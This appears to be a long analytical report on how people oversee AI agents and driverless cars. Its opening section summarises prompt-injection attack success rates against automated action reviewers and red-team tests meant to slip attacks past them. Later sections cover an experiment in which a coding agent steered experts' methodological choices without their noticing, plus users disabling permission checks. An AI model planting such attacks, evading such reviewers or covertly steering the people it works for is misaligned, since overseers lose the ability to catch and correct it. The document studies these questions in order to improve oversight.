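An agent that reads web pages and files may come across instructions that an attacker planted there. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

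The perfect score is weak evidence that auto mode works, though, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models without it. If that figure covers three models with 720 attempts each, only two attacks succeeded, so the automated reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The OpenAI results are better evidence about automated review in general, because the attack success rate fell from 19.03% without the reviewer to 5.83% with it. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version, which could change the result.

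Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the improvement extended to attacks that Anthropic didn't know about. Because Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday work.

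### How much work is left for the reviewer

For the engineer whose ten agents send 40 requests an hour, the benefit depends heavily on how clear her instructions are. If the automated reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, her agents get about one false block every six hours, and they can usually find another way. A single session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after an average of 5,000 harmless actions.

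In the stress test, the automated reviewer blocked 32% of acceptable actions. At that rate, her agents would face about 13 false blocks an hour. If the blocks were independent, an agent would have three in a row about once every 44 actions, so she would hear from one of her agents roughly once an hour. In practice it could be more often, because an agent that retries a blocked action with slight changes may well be blocked again.

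Being asked once an hour is still far better than getting 40 requests. But these would be the cases that neither the agent nor the automated reviewer could settle, so each would probably take her longer to understand and keep her other agents waiting longer.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

The paid testers may have clicked through requests because they didn't care about the code. A second Anthropic study, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026), used experts and a task that required thought. It starts from the usual assumption that experts who work with an agent still make the important decisions themselves.

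Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this with 50 people who analyse cause and effect in data. Each worked with Claude Code to estimate whether an invented advisory programme for farms had raised productivity, then recommended whether to expand it. They had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip for each decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

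Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The rate ranged from 81% for decisions about which farms to include to 92% for decisions about how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Among participants who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case, 60% changed their minds when the agent disagreed and 6% did when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

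The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of participants recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was not quite significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs confirmation, but it suggests that a reviewer who examines only an agent's last step could miss most of its influence.

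Participants rarely acknowledged the agent's influence. When they explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Asking reviewers whether they decided independently is therefore a poor way to detect an agent's influence.

These results don't show that the experts made mistakes, because both options were always defensible and following good arguments is reasonable. The researchers also made the agents' preferences stronger than they might be in ordinary work, and they registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Using the agent may have improved the work. Three of the 50 participants made serious errors, compared with six of 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the groups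 aren't comparable.

The most useful finding for approval gates is that the experts deferred even though they had only one agent and about an hour. More reviewer time would therefore not necessarily produce more independent decisions. Many approval requests include the agent's reason for the action, which Anthropic withholds from its automated reviewer. A company could ask reviewers to record their own view before they see that reason, but this may not be enough, because many participants abandoned views they had already stated.

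Paying people to be right may do little to protect them from an AI's wrong suggestions. In July 2026, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro published five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI made people much less willing to say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

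## What usage data from deployed agents show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests, and in August it reported 97%. Unlike the 1,053 paid testers, these users were mostly doing their own work and had something to lose. But nobody had planted dangerous commands among their requests, so the figures don't show how many approvals were mistakes.

The rise from 93% to 97% may mean little, because newer models may propose fewer bad actions, the group of users has changed, and neither source explains how Anthropic calculated the percentages.

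### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review requests. If one request in 33 deserves a refusal, a perfectly careful engineer would approve 97% of them, but so would an engineer who reads none of them and refuses one in 33 because she has changed her mind about the task.

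Decisions with lasting consequences may be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzed about a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an engineer who reviews 40 requests an hour would see an irreversible action about once every three hours. Her requests are probably riskier than the average action, because many systems let agents read files without asking, but she might still refuse very few even if she reviewed them carefully.

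The tester study offers a rough check on what people refuse at work. If Claude Code's users caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and refused nothing else, 22% of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate, which is hard to believe. So users either catch dangerous commands much more often than the testers did or refuse mostly for other reasons, such as a harmless command doing the wrong thing.

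Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users review plans more closely than commands. That is plausible, because a plan arrives before the work starts, when users still remember what they asked for. But the rate could also be high because a plan contains many steps. A user who objects to 3% of steps would object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans, even if they read plans and commands with equal care. Users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

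The time people take to answer would be more informative than either rate. An engineer who approves a change to a live database within a second hasn't evaluated it, regardless of what share of requests she refuses.

### Standing permissions and sessions without checks

Approval rates cover only the requests that still reach a person. Claude Code users can write rules that let it run certain kinds of commands without asking again. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands by June 2026. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

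A narrow rule can be sensible, such as one that lets an agent run a program that only tidies the layout of code, because an engineer can consider it carefully once instead of carelessly approving a hundred requests. But Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow everything that runs in a programming language such as Python. The second permission is effectively as broad, since a Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or start any other command. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those with a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited permission. If they refer only to people with a rule, about a quarter of all users did so.

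62% of users had either switched off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Users are very unlikely to have misunderstood the option to switch off the checks, because it is called "dangerously skip permissions".

Standing permissions can make a reviewer look more careful than she is. Suppose an engineer gets 100 requests a day, 90 of them for Python commands, and refuses one of the other ten. Her approval rate is 99%. If she then lets all Python commands run automatically, she sees only ten requests a day and her approval rate falls to 90%, while 90 commands run unreviewed. A company measuring its oversight should count unreviewed actions as well as those a person approved.

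*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article from Anthropic, reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro hated approving every agent action, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip the checks altogether. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, set up a small model to review his agents' actions. It approved the routine ones, about 90%, and sent the sensitive ones to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped his prototype when auto mode came out.

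How often software blocks actions is as hard to interpret as how often people approve them. At Gusto, a software company, auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that it is useful. But in Anthropic's own tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block, so false alarms alone could account for Gusto's figure.

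### Interrupting the agent instead of approving each step

People who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by monitoring its actions instead of approving them.

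The rise in interruptions may not reflect closer monitoring. A user who sees an approval request can stop an action by refusing the request. Once she has turned requests off, she has to interrupt the agent to stop the same action, so interruptions would rise even if she paid no more attention than before. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Preventing harm isn't among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have prevented it.

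The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who dislike working with an unsupervised agent may never have reached that number.

People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. Zhou told Vorwerck that he started an agent at ten in the evening and it ran until five in the morning, when it had finished three code changes. He could review the changes afterward but couldn't have interrupted the agent while he was asleep.

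Customers' agents showed a similar pattern. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A Claude model made these classifications from single actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether customers checked the results later, so actual oversight may be higher.

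Agents ask people for more than approval. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was seeking approval or confirmation in 11% of cases. It stopped more often to have the user choose between approaches (35%) or to get test results and diagnostic information (21%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how often harm occurred with human approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from a live database.

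Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested reached at least that severity in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was also higher in manually approved sessions at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. This happens whenever the system flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. But auto mode lets agents work longer between interruptions, so each session may contain more actions that could go wrong, and auto mode might compare even better if harm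 were measured per action.

Users also chose their own mode, and some choose it according to the risk. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches from auto mode to checking each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more of the work in which an agent can damage a production system. A promotional article about three companies can't show how common this practice is. The practice also wouldn't easily explain the gap for minor harm, which an agent can do in any project.

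Even sessions with manual approval may have had little human review. If a user had allowed all Python commands, the agent could have done the damage without requesting approval. The comparison therefore suggests that auto mode is safer than approval gates as people use them, but it provides little evidence of how auto mode compares with a reviewer who reads every request.

### How Anthropic's staff spend their time

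The most detailed account of a workplace with many agents also comes from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The study drew on staff records, agent activity logs, calendars, Slack messages and 17 interviews (Dominguez, 2026, *The Agent Workforce Kit*).

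Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and the whole week if that output doubled.

Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The figure counts sessions, not hours, so it doesn't show how much of their working time people spend managing agents. It also leaves out any reading or checking that people do without opening a session.

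Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. In the machine-repair example, with 20 minutes of work between two-minute reviews, one reviewer would need about fifty agents before each spent 80% of its time waiting, and few people are likely to run so many. An agent that works for one minute and then waits four minutes for an answer also waits 80% of the time. A person who isn't overloaded can produce the same figure by leaving a session open during a meeting. The figure is evidence that people are slower than agents, but not that reviewers have no time left.

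The junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, so fewer newcomers may learn to judge code there, which could add to the shortage of reviewers in later years. Anthropic may hire experienced people from elsewhere, but that wouldn't help the industry as a whole.

In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's engineers also described a shift towards higher-level work managing AI systems. Some said colleagues now asked Claude first and so came to them with fewer questions. Neither the survey nor the complaint in Quiroz-Gutierrez's headline, which comes from a single employee, measures fatigue. A useful study would compare how tired people say they are with how well they catch planted mistakes, across people who supervise different numbers of agents.

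### A company where code outgrew its reviewers

Code review leaves better records than approval requests do. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and colleagues can comment on it or approve it before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026.

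In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. Not all of this increase was due to AI. He et al. put the gain within each developer's own work at about 1.5 times in their main estimate. The reviewers' workload, however, depended on the total number of pull requests, which had grown by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5.

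| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers did at least as much work as before. Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without any human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so it is as hard to interpret as an approved command in Claude Code.

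He et al. say that the load per reviewer doubled, a figure they appear to get by dividing the growth in all pull requests by the growth in reviewers. But a smaller share of pull requests received human review, so the number each person reviewed probably grew less, by a factor of about 1.6 if the number of reviewers per pull request stayed the same.

### Longer reviews and a queue that people bypassed

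After the target took effect, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a bottleneck that arises when AI speeds up writing but review capacity stays the same. But a general backlog would have delayed both kinds of pull request, since they faced the same busy reviewers in the same month. The difference fits better with AI-written code being harder to review, or with reviewers putting it off. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the company may have labelled some kinds of work as AI-written more readily than others.

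The backlog is clearer in the slowest cases. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell.

The average time to merge improved because fewer pull requests went through careful review. Late in the study, the company began sending some through AI review and automatic approval. This resembles the rule in Wang and Rachev's model, under which fewer cases reach a person as the queue grows. A manager who looked only at this average could have concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

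Code quality didn't visibly collapse. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers who submitted AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but also more new features, so they seem to have been busier overall. However, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. He and colleagues can't tell whether these bug fixes corrected old mistakes or new ones. Counting reverts also misses problems that nobody has noticed yet, or that developers fix with another change instead of undoing the first.

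The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, so He and colleagues consider the gain in output an upper bound. Their results also only partly apply to approval gates. A developer can do other work while a pull request waits a day for review, but an agent that stops for approval sits idle, so its reviewer is under more pressure to answer quickly.

Open-source AI projects show a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, the same share as before coding agents were in use. The rate for pull requests with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people caused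 it.

The rate was lowest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. Other people reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests. The comparable figure in early 2024, before this group had agents, was about 50%. That was already lower than the rate for other contributors, and the gap has since widened.

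## The Waymo backlog during the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic signals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of driverless cars in the area. Many of them sent requests for human help at about the same time, the responses came late, and cars stood still in the road. The incident is the clearest public case of many AI systems waiting for a few people, because both Waymo and the city described it to regulators in detail.

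A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes it first asks a person to confirm that it can cross, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. This is an approval request, and the car waits at the junction until it gets an answer. Operators answer these requests but don't drive the car. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo says that software assigns each request to a free operator trained for that kind of question. The operator usually sends advice within seconds, and the car can reject it.

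### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The timeline comes mainly from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services, and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). The times given by the utility come from Smart Cities Dive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
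| 1:09 pm | The utility notices a significant outage |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Cars send far more requests than usual, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stationary Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
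| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its rides |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless cars |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency department, said problems began almost immediately. Both accounts could be right, because the car that firefighters moved at 2:20 may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal.

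Waymo suspended service almost an hour after requests surged. Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked Waymo's chief executive to take the company's cars off the streets, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Lurie says Waymo responded well once the city told it about the problems, but should have acted sooner on its own.

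Suspending rides stopped new trips but left cars on the streets. Waymo let passengers finish their journeys, and empty cars still had to drive to a parking place or depot, probably often through more intersections with dark signals. This may be why the city received most of its reports after the suspension, though people may also have reported some problems late.

### Stops and vehicles

At a hearing in January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*). Three weeks later it disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The CPUC counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't continue without outside help.

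Some reports gave the number of stops as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But according to Waymo's filing, only 829 of its cars drove in the area during those hours, so no more than 829 could have stopped. If all of them did, they stopped about twice each on average.

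Waymo says not all the stops were at dark signals, since some cars were stuck in traffic or behind another vehicle. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. A company spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars, some of which were parked out of the way of traffic.

The number of stops doesn't show how bad they were, because a two-minute stop counts the same as a forty-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The best-known figure Waymo cites in its defence is that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but this may include cars that waited ten minutes before crossing.

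In city records, SFMTA found 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA considers these figures an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything.

### Forty-three cars for each operator

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per operator. About half of the operators work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. They don't watch the cars, and they respond only when a car sends a request.

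Seventy operators can be enough on an ordinary day. Suppose each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps 25 of the 70 operators busy. Because the cars are in different cities and have different problems, their requests rarely cluster. More than 75 requests would arrive in less than one minute in a thousand, and the operators could handle 140 a minute.

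A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same problem. Suppose 800 of them send requests to the operators at once. The operators can handle 90 extra requests a minute, so the backlog takes about nine minutes to clear (see the arithmetic for bursts in the section on queueing theory). But a car that crosses one dark signal soon reaches the next. If each car asks again after five minutes of driving, the backlog never clears, and about 350 of the 800 cars are waiting at any moment, for almost four minutes each.

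As with agents that stop for approval, the number of robotaxis waiting for help can't exceed the number in the area. But a waiting robotaxi takes up space and slows the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis that then need help too.

Waymo's letter to Markey suggests another reason operators' workload can outgrow staffing. Cars ordinarily resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an operator answers, but at the dark signals, according to Waymo's filing, they waited for the answer. If cars normally resolve 80% of requests themselves and then resolve none, the operators' workload grows fivefold even if the cars send no more requests than usual. Waymo hasn't published the real percentages.

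Waymo also says that its cars need help less often per mile as they improve, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. This could make the next blackout worse. If cars need help half as often and Waymo halves the number of operators per car, each operator would be as busy as before on an ordinary day, but 800 simultaneous requests would take twice as long to clear.

### What Senator Markey's inquiry found

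Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies with self-driving vehicles how often their vehicles request help, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo argued that the raw number isn't important because cars settle most requests themselves. But outsiders can't calculate how busy Waymo's operators are, or how large a surge they could handle, without knowing how many requests reach a person and how long each one takes.

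Senator Markey's report criticises Waymo for using operators overseas. A message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a car and an operator abroad, compared with 150 for an operator in the United States. This difference didn't matter during the blackout, when cars waited for minutes. The report also shows the danger of judging operators mainly by their speed. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after an operator gave it incorrect information. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

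### Would more operators have helped?

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the March hearing, concluded that Waymo needs more staff and a way to add workers in emergencies (The Voice of San Francisco). Missy Cummings, who led the drone experiment described earlier, calls for federal rules requiring backup operators for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

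A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of operators may not have been the main problem. If a car had asked for confirmation before each of the 7,000 crossings, and each answer had taken 30 seconds, operators would have needed 58 hours in total. Seventy people could do that work in 50 minutes, and the crossings were spread over an afternoon and evening. Waymo also says that its cars ask only occasionally.

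So something else must have added to the load or reduced the number of people able to handle it. Operators may have needed several minutes for each junction because traffic was chaotic. Cars may have sent the same request repeatedly, or sent other requests because they were stuck. Only some operators may have been trained to answer these questions, and fewer than 70 people may have been on duty in December.

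Smith speculates that the way companies manage requests could also be at fault. He has seen poor systems for sorting, queueing and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and says they can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also speculates that the cars may have rejected the operators' advice. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the breakdown an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

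Extra staff would help if each request took a long time, but much less if the cars rejected the advice or the software assigned requests badly. Waymo hasn't published enough to tell which of these caused the backlog.

### Emergency services in a second queue

The blackout also overloaded Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to it, lasting two hours and 36 minutes in total. One call lasted 53 minutes, and the dispatcher was on hold for most of it according to SFMTA's filing, or all of it according to some reports. The other 30 calls averaged about three and a half minutes.

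The city's 911 centre was receiving about 40% more calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis, so dispatchers had little time to spend on hold with Waymo. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars, which had left some of them stuck, had also delayed answers on the hotline.

There had been a warning before the blackout, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

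When a company doesn't respond, emergency crews do its work. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo knows of two cases on 20 December in which emergency crews moved a car, while SFMTA counts at least four. Carroll complained that her city's crews had become "default roadside assistance". At the hearing, Waymo agreed that the industry relies too much on emergency crews.

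### Where a car should wait

Videos showed some Waymo cars waiting in front of dark traffic signals and others in the middle of the intersection, where drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025).

For years, Smith has wanted a stricter definition of the "minimal risk condition", the safe state a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue. Under the industry's classification, a level 4 system must be able to reach that state by itself, while a level 3 system may depend on a person. Smith says a car that just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in level 3.

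Aurora says it designed its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, whenever no operator answers, whatever the reason (Aurora). Waymo's cars look for a place to pull over if they lose their connection to the operators. But in the blackout the connection apparently worked and the answers came late, so this safeguard may never have been triggered.

With a time limit, a car could treat a late answer like a lost connection. After a minute, for example, it would stop waiting to cross and look for a place to park. Finding one would be harder in a crowded city than on a freeway with a shoulder, and a car that has already entered the junction may have nowhere to go. The car should send its request before it enters, while it can still turn off or pull over.

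Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, much like the deadlocked agents described earlier. To clear such a jam, someone has to see all the blocked cars at once and release them in the right order.

### One message for the whole fleet

Waymo's most important change is that it can now mark an area as blacked out and send that information to every car there. The cars can use it to identify why signals are dark and cross without requesting help. At the March hearing, product director Chinmay Jain said the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" during such outages (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

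Marking the streets without power is a grouped decision, as described in the section on conflicting requests. Someone at Waymo judges once that the power is out, so operators don't have to judge it again at every junction. This works for any number of cars in the area, whereas relying on extra operators would mean adding more as the fleet grows. But someone has to notice the outage and mark the right streets.

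The change also removes a safety check. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it had few cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It hasn't said how often operators told a car not to cross. The more often they did, the more often cars may now cross when a person would have stopped them.

Waymo has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it should no longer need the mayor to tell it about one. It says it has improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, given its hotline workers more training, and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It promised to stay in contact with the city during large events.

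The supervisors were not convinced. Waymo gave no number for the additional staff and wouldn't commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software. Jain rejected the criticism of using operators abroad, saying their location had made no difference during the blackout.

### Fireworks, floods and storms

San Francisco's robotaxis have had several problems since then, but none of the events described here tested the new response to dark signals. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Telling the cars about a power cut would not have prevented this.

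On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded some streets and Waymo cars again blocked junctions. After several incidents, the company paused its San Francisco service at about 11 am (Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026)). Engadget also reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio instead of stopping. Making cars more decisive prevents requests at a dark signal but can be dangerous at the edge of a flooded street.

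Five days after the November flooding, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before a forecast storm arrived (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). During the blackout, it had taken almost six hours to suspend rides after the first traffic signals went dark. Pausing early prevents a backlog by keeping cars off the road, but it leaves passengers without the service. It also requires a warning, and Waymo had none before the substation fire.

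## Operating rules in guidance and law

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend its rides after requests for help surged. A company that decides beforehand how much work each reviewer can take, and what to do when work exceeds that level, doesn't have to improvise during an emergency. Public bodies, security groups and cloud companies have begun to publish rules for managing this workload, but few of the rules have been tested in trials.

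### A load limit for each reviewer

The most specific proposal is the load limit in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for the country's industry department. The limit applies to each reviewer, at each level of risk, over a set period such as an hour. When the load exceeds the limit, the company slows or pauses agents, or adds reviewers.

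The framework gives no number, so each company has to work out its own. Suppose an engineer reviews full time, and her company limits reviews to 42 minutes of each hour, the 70% that Cummings and Mitchell took from earlier studies. High-risk requests take her ten minutes and medium-risk ones take two. The company therefore allows two high-risk and eleven medium-risk requests an hour.

One morning, eight agents each send two medium-risk requests an hour, and other agents send two high-risk ones. Together these need 52 minutes of review. Pausing three of the eight cuts this to 40 minutes, and slowing all eight by a third has nearly the same effect. Either way, the company loses some of the agents' work. A second engineer who knows the systems would let the company keep all the agents running.

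A limit on total requests would be simpler but much weaker. Thirteen requests an hour is manageable if two are high-risk, but thirteen high-risk requests would take 130 minutes to review.

Pausing an agent also has to stop any agents it has started, because they could otherwise keep sending requests. The framework describes supervising agents that shut down while the agents under them keep running, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them.

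The limit is meant to leave 18 minutes of each hour free, but a manager may be tempted to fill them. It also depends on an accurate figure for review time, which a manager can't get from a log of ten-second approvals.

### Signs that review is failing

The framework lists six measures to track. None is conclusive alone, because each can change for a harmless reason.

| Measure | Possible warning | Harmless explanation |
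|---|---|---|
| Age of pending requests | Rises because reviewers are falling behind | One hard case is holding up the rest |
| Approvals per hour | Rises because reviewers are skimming | More reviewers are on shift |
| Time per decision | Falls because reviewers have stopped reading | Requests have become easier to judge |
| Share of actions escalated | Rises, so overload is likely to follow | A new kind of agent is on trial |
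| Share of requests that reviewers refuse or change | Falls because they go along with the agent | Agents propose fewer bad actions |
| Share of planted bad requests caught | Falls because scrutiny has declined | The planted requests have become harder |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers spend more time on more complex requests. An engineer who spends forty seconds each on a one-line change and a change to twelve services probably isn't reading the longer one. They add their own proposal to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

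They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to score well on the measure. For example, if a company rewards long decision times, reviewers can open a request and answer email until enough time has passed.

### Planted requests

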